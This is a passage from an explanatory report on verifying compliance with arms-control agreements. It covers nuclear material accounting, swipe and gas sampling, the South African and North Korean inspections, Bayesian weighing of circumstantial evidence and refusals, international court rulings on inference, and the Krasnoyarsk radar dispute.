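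The United States also made 36.1 tons of plutonium in reactors that used heavy water instead of graphite. The National Academies knew of no comparable method for those reactors, but *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) cites a method for them by Alex Gasner and Alexander Glaser, and work by Antonio Figueroa and Malte Göttsche on reconstructing a reactor's history from the waste left after reprocessing.

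Hidden production of enriched uranium is harder to infer. In principle, inspectors could measure all the depleted uranium a country has produced and calculate how much enriched uranium it made. But the United States alone stores about 500,000 tons of depleted uranium in some 60,000 steel cylinders, left over from making many grades of fuel as well as weapons material. The National Academies doubted that such a survey would produce a useful total. They thought inspectors could instead sample cylinders at random, date the contents from their radioactive decay, and compare the results with the plant's records.

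*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) describes enriched uranium as the only main bomb material without an established forensic method. It cites an estimate that total past production worldwide is uncertain by plus or minus 120 tons, enough for about 5,000 weapons. The paper proposes using PTFE (Teflon) as a record of past radiation. Each uranium isotope emits alpha particles with a characteristic energy, which damage the plastic to a characteristic depth and change how much heat it gives off when it recrystallizes. In the laboratory, the method could distinguish the dose expected from making weapons-grade uranium from the dose expected from making reactor fuel, even for the quantity in a single weapon. The method is promising but not yet ready for inspections, because conditions in an old plant with an uncertain history differ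 greatly from those in the laboratory.

### Particles and gases from a plant nobody declared

A material balance is useful only for a plant that inspectors know about. To find or expose an undeclared one, they look for material that escaped from it. They wipe filter paper over walls and equipment and analyse the particles that stick to it. The isotopes can show whether uranium was enriched above a given level, or roughly when plutonium was separated. Inspectors have found particles of plutonium in North Korea and of highly enriched uranium in Iran this way. The National Academies thought that swipe samples from a suspect building were highly likely to detect any significant enrichment or reprocessing there.

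Finding the building is much harder, and how hard depends on the type of plant. Reactor fuel contains krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when workers at a reprocessing plant dissolve the fuel to extract plutonium. The gas hardly reacts with anything, so it is extremely difficult to trap. A 1999 IAEA study estimated that an air sampler could detect a small reprocessing plant from more than 100 kilometres downwind. In the study, 26 stations were enough to cover the likely locations in a million-square-kilometre area of the Middle East.

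For uranium, the same study found that 26 stations could cover only a tiny fraction of that area. A modern centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might release between 0.01 and 1 gram. It also would not stand out from above, since even a plant ten times as productive would need roughly the floor area and electricity of a large commercial building. A reactor making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year, by contrast, would give off as much heat as a small city.

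Gas and fresh particles are evidence that a plant has been operating, but they are little help in detecting plutonium or uranium that a state made long ago and left off its declaration. Unless someone finds the store or catches a forged record, the evidence for an old hidden stock is a shortfall in the material balance.

### How much can hide in the margin of error?

Suppose a state really has 100 tons of material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons. The National Academies calculate that the state could confidently hide only about 0.4 tons, which would escape detection 94 per cent of the time. They call it a common misperception that the state could safely hide up to 2 tons.

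A bell-shaped distribution of errors gives the same figure. "Within 2 tons" means that 95 per cent of the inspectors' estimates would fall between 98 and 102 tons. In a bell curve, 95 per cent of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, so one standard deviation, σ, is 2 ÷ 1.96, or about 1.02 tons. The inspectors object if the declared total is more than 2 tons below their estimate. If the state hides *h* tons, it declares 100 − *h*, and they will object only if their estimate happens to be above 102 − *h*. The chance that the state escapes is therefore

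Φ((2 − *h*) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For 0.4 tons, this is Φ(1.57), or 94 per cent. The same formula gives the chances for other amounts:

| Tons hidden | Chance that inspectors object | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

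A state that hid the full 2 tons would have an even chance of getting away with it. Inspectors would object to an honest state 2.5 per cent of the time and to a state hiding 0.4 tons 6 per cent of the time, so an objection would do little to distinguish the two. If they instead objected whenever the declaration was more than 1 ton below their estimate, they would catch a state hiding 0.4 tons 28 per cent of the time, but they would also wrongly object to 16 per cent of honest declarations.

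A state that hides between 0.4 and about 3.7 tons runs a real risk of exposure, but inspectors have less than a 95 per cent chance of noticing. That risk might deter a cautious government from hiding 2 tons, although inspectors would miss that amount half the time. Even the 0.4 tons that a state could hide with confidence would matter, since it would be 50 significant quantities if the material were plutonium.

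The calculation assumes that the inspectors' estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but in a real inspection, a consistent mistake about waste, for example, would push every estimate in the same direction. The state also would not know in advance how precise the inspectors' estimate would be, which should make the state more cautious.

The National Academies applied this reasoning to actual arsenals. They assumed that the uncertainty in a national total would be at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium, and that a state could confidently hide about a fifth of it. They also allowed for the fact that an experienced state can make more than one weapon from a significant quantity. The results, based on estimates of stocks from 2004, vary enormously with the size of the programme:

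| State | Accounting uncertainty (significant quantities) | What the state could confidently hide from the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | Several hundred weapons |
| United States | 1,400 | Several hundred weapons |
| France | 60 | One or two dozen weapons |
| United Kingdom | 50 | One or two dozen weapons |
| China | 40 | One or two dozen weapons |
| Pakistan | 2 | At most one or two weapons |
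| India | 1 | At most one or two weapons |
| Israel | 1 | At most one or two weapons |

Even where material accounting can't reveal a hidden stock, a defector or a forged document could still expose it. But the limits of accounting imply that material balances become more useful as arsenals shrink only if the production history is also short. Even if Russia dismantled nearly all its weapons, inspectors would still be uncertain about everything it had produced since the 1940s.

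Existing weapons add another uncertainty, because governments keep the amount of material in each one secret. The National Academies imagine a state that declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. Even if inspectors were certain that the state never made more than 500 kilograms, each weapon might contain only 4 kilograms. The declared weapons would then account for 400 kilograms, and the remaining 100 kilograms could be in 25 undeclared weapons.

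### South Africa opens its files

South Africa is the best test of the method because its nuclear weapons programme was small and its government cooperated. It signed an agreement for IAEA inspections on 16 September 1991, ten days after it finished melting down the uranium from its bombs. The inventory it submitted the following month listed the material but did not mention a weapons programme, as Harvard's Belfer Center notes.

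South Africa made its highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant between 1978 and 1989. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the government at first offered inspectors only the plant's operating records. The inspectors wanted more and obtained the plant's accounts, figures for its electricity use since 1980, the records of a second enrichment plant and a history of uranium imports. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s.

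The inspectors' uranium-235 balance for the pilot plant did not close. They reported an "apparent discrepancy" and suspected that the depleted uranium was its source. The operators had measured their product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the waste, which they considered nearly worthless. The National Academies put the waste at about 370 tons, in some 600 cylinders. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in its average uranium-235 concentration would change the balance by 37 kilograms. The other records, including those on electricity and on which parts of the plant had been running, were consistent with the declared output. The IAEA reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence of missing material, although it had not yet explained the discrepancy.

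After de Klerk's announcement in March 1993, inspectors gained access to the weapons programme's buildings, surviving papers and former staff. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) says they examined many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to this plant. The new information substantially reduced the discrepancy. Samples from some of the cylinders also confirmed that the depleted uranium held more uranium-235 than the accounts had recorded, so material that had seemed missing was in the waste. The inspectors concluded that the plant could have made about as much weapons uranium as South Africa had declared.

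The remaining uncertainty was up to 25 kilograms, which is one significant quantity and roughly 5 per cent of the declared stock. Measuring every cylinder would have narrowed it somewhat, but the IAEA decided that the extra confidence was not worth the expense. Some gaps could not be closed because officials had destroyed most of the classified documents before the announcement, and nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices. The staff had thought of it as ordinary metal.

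The first investigation also failed to detect that South Africa had built nuclear bombs. In 1992 inspectors visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. A year later they learned that South Africa had sunk two test shafts there in 1976 and 1977, before it had enough uranium for a device, and had then abandoned the site. The inspectors had calculated the uranium balance correctly, but they could not tell from it what the uranium had been for.

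The IAEA took much longer to reach the stronger conclusion that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. Abdul Samad Minty, who represented South Africa on the agency's board, noted that this conclusion came after nearly 18 years, in a report for 2010. It took that long even though the programme had built only six weapons and the government wanted inspectors to succeed.

### North Korea's mismatched samples

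In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from making nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated plutonium from some damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Christensen and colleagues give the declared amount as about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples of this plutonium and of the liquid waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

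Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match, because their isotopes depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea's plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste did not fit each other or the claim that there had been only one reprocessing operation. Hans Blix, the agency's head, described the plutonium and waste in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), as "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be undeclared waste that matched the declared plutonium, and undeclared plutonium that matched the declared waste. The samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

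This was strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, since it came from materials that North Korea had itself presented. But it gave almost no indication of how much plutonium was undeclared, and Blix said the analysis could not establish whether it was grams or kilograms. To get an upper limit, analysts had to estimate how much of the reactor's fuel North Korea could have removed during a 70-day shutdown in 1989, which was somewhere between half and all of it. One estimate put the possible total as high as 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two or more bombs, while Christensen and colleagues' simulation of the reactor gave about 9 kilograms for a complete load of fuel.

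Inspectors could narrow this range if they found the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that extracting each kilogram would leave about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 14 kilograms would leave about 2,800 cubic metres. According to a United Nations account, the United States supplied satellite pictures of two undeclared structures of the kind normally used for nuclear waste. Inspectors had already visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building, but photographs taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

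North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either place. It said both were military sites, and objected that the IAEA was using information from another country. In its statement in a United Nations (1995) conference document, North Korea argues that the agency had no right to inspect military sites, and that opening those around its nuclear facilities would amount to disarming itself. Blix replied that a military presence could not exempt a site within a nuclear centre, and offered to discuss how to protect legitimate secrets. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, the first time the agency had used this power at an undeclared site. North Korea rejected the request and on 12 March announced it would leave the treaty.

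On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council. The board had determined that North Korea was denying access it was obliged to give and that the agency therefore could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, but it did not accuse the country of building bombs.

Inspectors had one more chance to settle the amount in spring 1994, when North Korea began to unload the reactor, which held about 8,000 fuel rods. If it had replaced only a few hundred damaged rods in 1989, as it claimed, the replacements would be less radioactive than their neighbours. If it had replaced the whole load, there would be no such differences between neighbours. Measuring about 300 rods might have distinguished the two cases, but only if inspectors knew where each rod had been in the reactor. In May Blix warned that the opportunity would be lost within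 days (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The operators unloaded the rods very quickly and mixed up their positions, apparently on purpose.

A deal between the United States and North Korea then froze the programme until the deal collapsed in 2003, with the question still open. Christensen and colleagues think that North Korea's 2008 claim to have 30 kilograms of plutonium seems to support a full unloading in 1989, though this is another declaration rather than a measurement. They also note that the reactor's graphite still holds a record of its lifetime output, if inspectors are ever allowed to drill it. They propose measuring antineutrinos, which a running reactor emits in large numbers and no practical shield can stop. A detector outside the building could track the plutonium inside without relying on the operator's records. This looks feasible for a working reactor, but for buried waste they estimate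 that the background in a detector at the surface would be hundreds or thousands of times stronger than the signal.

South Africa's accounts also did not balance at first, but more records and samples reduced the discrepancy. North Korea's government withheld the records and samples that might have explained its own discrepancy.

### Iran and Syria

From 2019, swipe samples revealed particles of processed uranium at several sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy inspectors. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at some of these sites, as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It could not say what had become of the material. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. Inspectors then lost track of Iran's declared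 stock as well, whereas in South Africa they had been able to start from a stock they could weigh. They returned to Iran's Bushehr power station in late August, but the IAEA (2026) was still seeking terms for visiting the attacked facilities. The IAEA (2025) had already warned that the longer it could not check Iran's declared inventories, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them.

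Syria's chemical weapons declaration raised the same problem. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Syria declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals, which other states helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then found traces of nerve agents, or of chemicals related to them, that the declaration did not explain. Bashar al-Assad's government amended the declaration repeatedly without resolving the discrepancies. His government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities gave inspectors access to sites, documents and people that their predecessors had withheld. At the start of 2026, more than 12 years after the first declaration, the organisation still had not accepted Syria's declaration as complete.

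## How much can circumstantial evidence prove?

If North Korea's declaration had been true, its plutonium and waste should have matched, so the mismatch was strong evidence that the declaration was false. Most signs of a secret programme are weaker. Trucks arriving at a closed site at night, or guards turning inspectors away, are more likely if a state is cheating, but they also happen in states that are complying. Jack Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article for CIA analysts, that evidence seldom settles a case and usually just makes one explanation more or less likely. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much the evidence should change that likelihood.

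### Odds before and after the evidence

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, the odds are 1 to 9. New evidence changes them as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state is cheating, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is complying. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's estimate of whether the state is cheating, however suspicious it looks.

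Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 9 that a state is cheating, then see unusual night traffic at a military site. They would expect such traffic 40 per cent of the time if the state were cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it were complying, a ratio of 4. They also learn that the state has imported specialised machine tools and that its leading scientists in the field have stopped publishing, and they give each of these a ratio of 4 too. If the three indicators are independent, the analysts can multiply the ratios to get 64. The odds become 64 to 9, a probability of about 88 per cent.

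The same result comes from imagining 10,000 states in this position, of which 1,000 are cheating. If each indicator appears in 40 per cent of the cheating states and 10 per cent of the others, all three appear together in 64 cheating states and 9 complying ones. The probability that a state showing all three is cheating is therefore 64 in 73, or about 88 per cent.

Indicators are independent if, among cheating states, those that show one are no more likely than the rest to show another, and the same is true among complying states. Suppose instead that all three reports came from one defector who spoke to three intelligence services. The services would agree whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. The analysts would then have only one piece of evidence, with a ratio of 4, and the probability of cheating would be about 31 per cent.

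Sources often overlap only in part, so analysts have to estimate how much each new report adds to the ones they have already counted. Suppose the probability of a violation starts at 10 per cent. If the first report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and overlap reduces the ratios of the next two to 2 and 1.5, the combined ratio is 12 (4 × 2 × 1.5) and the probability rises to about 57 per cent.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. The table applies the same indicators, each with a ratio of 4, to three different starting points:

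| Chance of cheating at the start | After one indicator | After three independent indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 39% |
| 10% | 31% | 88% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

After seeing all three indicators, an official who initially put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent still thinks the state is probably complying. One who started at 50 per cent, calculating just as correctly, is nearly certain that it is cheating. The National Academies similarly warn that a declaration well below the inspectors' estimate greatly strengthens the case against a state already under suspicion but may mean little on its own. In the earlier example of a state with 100 tons of material, inspectors were only about 2.4 times as likely to object if the state hid 0.4 tons as if it hid nothing.

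### What a refusal is worth

A refusal to admit inspectors is often the most conspicuous evidence outsiders have. How much it should count depends on how often the state would refuse if it had nothing forbidden to hide. The table compares two invented states, each with a 10 per cent chance of cheating at the start:

| | Habitually secretive state | Normally open state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing if cheating | 95% | 95% |
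| Chance of refusing if complying | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Chance of cheating after a refusal | 12% | 51% |
| Chance of cheating after consent | 3% | 0.6% |

Both states would almost certainly refuse a visit if they were cheating, and an accuser is likely to stress this. But the secretive state would probably refuse even if it were complying, so its refusal is almost worthless as evidence. Its consent would be more informative, because it would agree 20 per cent of the time if complying and only 5 per cent if cheating. Agreement therefore cuts the odds of cheating to a quarter of what they were, assuming the state has no time to empty the site first.

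Repeated refusals do not necessarily make the case stronger. If a secretive state turned away ten inspections and an analyst treated the refusals as independent, the combined ratio would be about 5.6. But if the guards were all following one standing order, as they may have been at Saddam Hussein's palaces, the analyst would have counted the same order ten times. An analyst can also count secrecy twice by giving a state worse starting odds because it is secretive and then treating its refusal as new evidence.

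A state therefore benefits somewhat from a reputation for refusing all inspectors. Negotiators can reduce that benefit by writing into the agreement a duty to admit inspectors and procedures that let the host shield unrelated secrets. A complying government then has less reason to refuse. If these terms lowered the chance that the secretive state would refuse while complying from 80 to 20 per cent, the ratio for that state would rise from 1.2 to almost 5. A refusal would also breach the agreement, whatever was at the site.

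### When finding nothing is evidence of compliance

A search that finds nothing is evidence of compliance only to the extent that it would have found a violation if there had been one. If a search has a probability *d* of detecting a violation and never raises a false alarm, the likelihood ratio of finding nothing is 1 − *d*. For a search that would detect a violation 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.1, so finding nothing lowers a 10 per cent chance of cheating to about 1 per cent. If the search would detect a violation only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

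The value of a clean result therefore depends on what the state might be hiding. A satellite survey that finds no undeclared reactor is good evidence that there isn't one, because a running reactor gives off so much heat, but it does little to rule out a small centrifuge plant. The same is true of silence from insiders. The National Academies estimate that even an experienced state would need at least several hundred people to make nuclear weapons in secret, any of whom might talk, whereas a store of old weapons needs very few. Ten years without a defector is therefore better evidence against a hidden factory than against a hidden store. Similarly, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) rates large undeclared data centres as easier to detect than small ones.

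Finding nothing in South Africa eventually became strong evidence of compliance because the government had opened its sites and files. The clean samples from the Vastrap test range in 1992 were much weaker evidence because they could not have revealed unused test shafts.

Analysts must also count the indicators they looked for and did not find. Suppose the analysts in the first example had checked ten independent indicators and found three. Each indicator would be absent in 60 per cent of cheating states and 90 per cent of complying ones, so each absence has a ratio of two-thirds. Seven absences reduce the combined ratio from 64 to about 3.7, and the probability of cheating from 88 per cent to 29 per cent. A report that listed only the three indicators they found would make cheating seem much more likely than the full evidence suggests.

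### Mines in the Corfu Channel

Judges face the same difficulty when one government controls the place where the evidence is. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 men died. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and found no mines in a second check in early 1945. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers found a newly laid field of 22 moored mines there. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states.

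Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. It hardly tried to show that Albania, which had no navy, had laid them itself. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded on to two minesweepers in a Yugoslav port a few days before the explosions. Britain added that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring country with mines of this type and had recently signed a treaty of alliance with Albania.

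The Court did not accept that this proved collusion. Kovacic's observations in port did not establish where the ships laid their mines, and the judges had no direct confirmation of what he said others had told him. Britain also had not proved that Yugoslavia possessed mines of this type. Under Bayes' rule, the alliance was weak evidence because the two governments would have been allies whether or not they had laid mines together.

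Britain's last argument was that Albania must at least have known about the minefield. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because that control could make direct proof impossible, the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

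Albania's conduct was one of two lines of evidence that persuaded the judges. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946. After the minefield was discovered, it protested strongly about the British minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters. It also did not set up a commission to investigate the explosions, whereas Greece did so immediately.

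The other was a physical test by the Court's naval experts, who calculated that laying the mines would have taken two to two and a half hours and brought the minelayers within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they sent a small, blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post. Observers there sighted it at 570 metres, could still see it at about 1,900, and heard its engine at 1,800. The experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed the minelayers. The Court ruled, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible for the explosions.

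The test was valuable because it checked the innocent explanation in practice. Albania's failure to protest could have had other causes, such as hostility to Britain or incompetence, but those would not explain how its lookouts missed ships so close to shore. The evidence also came from two separate sources, Albania's own diplomatic notes and an experiment, so an error in one would not have affected the other.

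*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, argued that the Court had in practice shifted the burden of proof and accepted inferences about Albania's knowledge that would not have been enough to prove complicity. The Court formally denied any shift in its judgment. It also required great certainty on both questions, and the evidence of complicity was much weaker than the evidence of knowledge, so a single standard could explain why the Court found knowledge but not complicity.

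The Court relied on what Britain found when it swept the channel for mines in November 1946, but ruled that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain had acted against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, and argued that it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The judges feared that, in practice, only the most powerful states would have a right to enter another country for evidence.

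### When a government withholds the documents

A tribunal draws an adverse inference when it counts a party's refusal to provide information as evidence against that party. In the Corfu case, the Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships had been sent to spy on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused, pleading naval secrecy. The Court drew no adverse inference and judged the voyage by what the ships had done.

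The International Court of Justice (2007) faced a more serious refusal when Bosnia accused Serbia and Montenegro of genocide. Bosnia wanted the full records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, but Serbia and Montenegro had blacked out passages as military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to obtain unedited copies and argued that the refusal should shift part of the burden of proof. The Court declined to request the copies, pointing out that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that judges might draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

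The two sides also disagreed about how much certainty the Court should require. Bosnia argued that it had to show only that its claims were more likely true than false, because the case concerned a breach of a treaty. The Court held that charges of exceptional gravity needed "fully conclusive" evidence. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible, but it did not find that Serbia had committed genocide itself. In *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (Institute for War and Peace Reporting, 2007), analysts argue that the missing records seriously affected the outcome. The best argument for requesting the records is that the Court could not have known whether they mattered without reading them.

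Neither judgment puts a number on the certainty it requires, but an example shows how the standards differ. If the initial chance of guilt is 10 per cent, an accuser needs two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, to make guilt more likely than not. Reaching 95 per cent takes four such indicators, and 99 per cent takes five.

In the 2007 judgment, the judges were also cautious about material that came from a single source or that a party had prepared for the case, and they gave particular weight to admissions that damaged the speaker's own side. Likelihood ratios explain these preferences. A party would prepare helpful material whether or not its claim was true, but an official has little reason to admit something damaging unless it is true. The judges gave no weight to a prosecutor's decision to charge someone with genocide, since a charge is only an allegation. They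 thought a decision to leave genocide out of an indictment might be significant, presumably because a prosecutor with good evidence of it would have included it.

The World Trade Organization has gone furthest in saying when a tribunal may draw an adverse inference. Brazil complained that a Canadian state lender had helped finance a sale of regional aircraft on subsidised terms. Canada refused to disclose the terms, even to the panel hearing the case, and said that the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were inadequate, although Canada had proposed most of them. The panel still declined to infer a subsidy, because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial one.

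On appeal in 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Canada had been obliged to answer and that panels may draw adverse inferences. It described such an inference as a reasonable conclusion from the facts and said it was not a punishment. Its members added that they "might well have concluded" that the missing information would have hurt Canada's case. But they found no legal error in the panel's decision, so the verdict of "not proven" stood. Canada's refusal therefore did it no harm in that case, although Brazil could bring another.

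A treaty can make the consequences of a refusal more predictable. Under the WTO's rules for another class of subsidy disputes, panels "should draw adverse inferences" when a party does not cooperate, and may rely on the best information otherwise available. Governments negotiating an arms agreement could adopt a similar clause. It would still need to allow for states that refuse everyone, because treating every refusal as a sign of guilt would mean misjudging the habitually secretive state in the earlier example.

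### Are the starting odds just politics?

Critics of Bayes' rule object that nobody can measure the chance that a state was cheating before the evidence arrived. Officials can therefore choose a starting figure that suits their policy, such as 50 per cent if they want to leave a treaty or 1 per cent if they want to keep it, and then present what they already believed as the result of a calculation.

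The reply is that these officials would disagree just as much without the calculation, but it would be harder to see why. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, notes that analysts hedge their conclusions with phrases such as "very likely" and "possibly", and that critics accuse them of trying to cover every outcome. Two officials can both sign a report that says cheating is "possible" even if one means 5 per cent and the other means 60. If they have to give odds, they must defend their different numbers, perhaps by pointing to past violations or to what the state would gain by cheating.

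Numbers can also show that a disagreement does not come from the starting odds. Two officials might both begin by putting the chance of a violation at 10 per cent. After a refusal, the one who thinks a complying government would usually have refused moves to 12 per cent, while the one who thinks it would usually have agreed moves to 51 per cent. They can investigate this difference by looking at how the government has responded to requests about harmless sites.

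The CIA tested Bayesian methods during the Cold War. *Sino Soviet Border Dispute* compared them with conventional warning methods, using analysts' weekly estimates in September of how likely war was before the 29th. Supporters of Bayesian methods, including Zlotnick and the psychologist Ward Edwards, argued that analysts could do better than such intuitive estimates. Experiments had suggested that people change their minds too little when new evidence arrives, so some researchers wanted people to judge only the likelihood ratio of each item and leave the multiplication to a computer. This may correct for excessive caution, but if three reports repeat the same rumour, the computer will count it three times unless someone enters where the reports came from.

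The agency's own users had doubts about the method. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes a trial on the Middle East, acknowledges "many limitations" and calls the results less satisfying than those of two other studies. The Middle East was the most complex of the three problems, and a dispute over a secretive state's compliance is likely to be at least as complex.

A single probability suggests more knowledge than anyone has. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) develops a way to use ranges instead and tests it on an arms inspection process with few or no data. The user enters limits for each uncertain probability and any known relationships, such as one event being twice as likely as another. Software then searches for the lowest and highest results that these constraints allow.

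The three independent indicators give a simple example. If officials can agree only that the starting chance of cheating was between 5 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 4 for each indicator gives a final probability between 77 and 94 per cent, so they should all conclude that the state is probably cheating. But if they think each ratio could be as low as 2, the final probability could be anywhere from 30 to 94 per cent, and the evidence no longer shows whether cheating is more likely than compliance.

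An official determined to reach a particular answer can still choose a convenient range, but colleagues can work backwards to see what the answer requires. To be 95 per cent sure of cheating after three independent indicators, each with a ratio of 4, the official must have started with a belief that the chance of cheating was about 23 per cent. Colleagues can ask the official to justify that starting figure.

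## Were past accusations built on circumstantial evidence right?

In a few old disputes over compliance, better evidence eventually came out, so the original accusations can be checked against it. The six accusations below, two of them against Iraq, are famous ones rather than a random sample of all those governments have made, so the share that proved right can't show how often such accusations are wrong in general. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) acknowledge a similar limit in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, since all four of their cases involved a violation.

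### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American analysts studying satellite photographs found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. It also required any new early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior might help direct interceptors. Negotiators had focused on large radars because they took five to seven years to build and satellites were bound to see them, whereas a state could build interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly.

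The Abalakovo radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). Builders had probably been working for at least two years before anyone in Washington noticed. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty did not restrict.

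Analysts could test this explanation against the photographs. Soviet satellite-tracking radars used antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together could follow an object across the sky. The antennas at Krasnoyarsk all tilted at 20 degrees, like those of the known early-warning radars, and they faced the one sector that the existing warning network did not cover. A satellite-tracking radar was unlikely to have both features.

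The radar's tilt was also evidence against a more alarming theory, that it would manage a missile defence of the whole country. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defences tilted at 25 degrees, five degrees different from this one. But that difference is small, and a radar built mainly for warning might still have had some use in a defence.

American agencies agreed that the radar broke the treaty but disagreed about its purpose. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. SAYS NEW RADAR IN SIBERIA IS 'POTENTIALLY QUITE VULNERABLE'* (1986), CIA officials thought it would give early warning, while the Pentagon's Richard Perle called such radars the foundation of any territorial defence. Koch and colleagues trace how the Reagan administration's public position hardened from "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 to a definite violation in February 1985. By December 1985 the administration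 was citing the radar as one of several signs that Moscow might be preparing a national missile defence.

In September 1987 three American congressmen toured the site with scientists, staff and journalists, who took more than 1,000 photographs. The congressmen thought the radar was intended for early warning and was badly suited to tracking satellites or directing interceptors. But they said it was not a violation, because it was so far from finished. Koch and colleagues disagree, because the treaty's negotiators had wanted to catch such radars long before they could operate. After the visit there was considerable agreement about the facts, but still a dispute over whether the unfinished radar violated the treaty.

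Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions in September 1989. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Soviet papers published in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) make this hard to believe. Katayev (1986), an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, had conceded in an internal note in December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. In November 1987, Shevardnadze himself had signed a memorandum on how to bargain over the radar.

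The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to improve early warning, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Former officials have said that Norilsk, a site in the far north that the treaty allowed, would have required expensive building on permafrost. They expected Washington to treat the Krasnoyarsk site as a technical breach. Hoffman notes that a secret CIA report in 1986 correctly identified the radar's purpose and the reason for its location. The accusation that the radar was in the wrong place was confirmed six years after the radar was discovered. The accusation that it was part of a national missile defence never gained comparable support, although Koch and colleagues think the full motive may never be known.

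### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Reports of an accident with a biological weapon reached the Western press early the next year. If the reports were true, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons.

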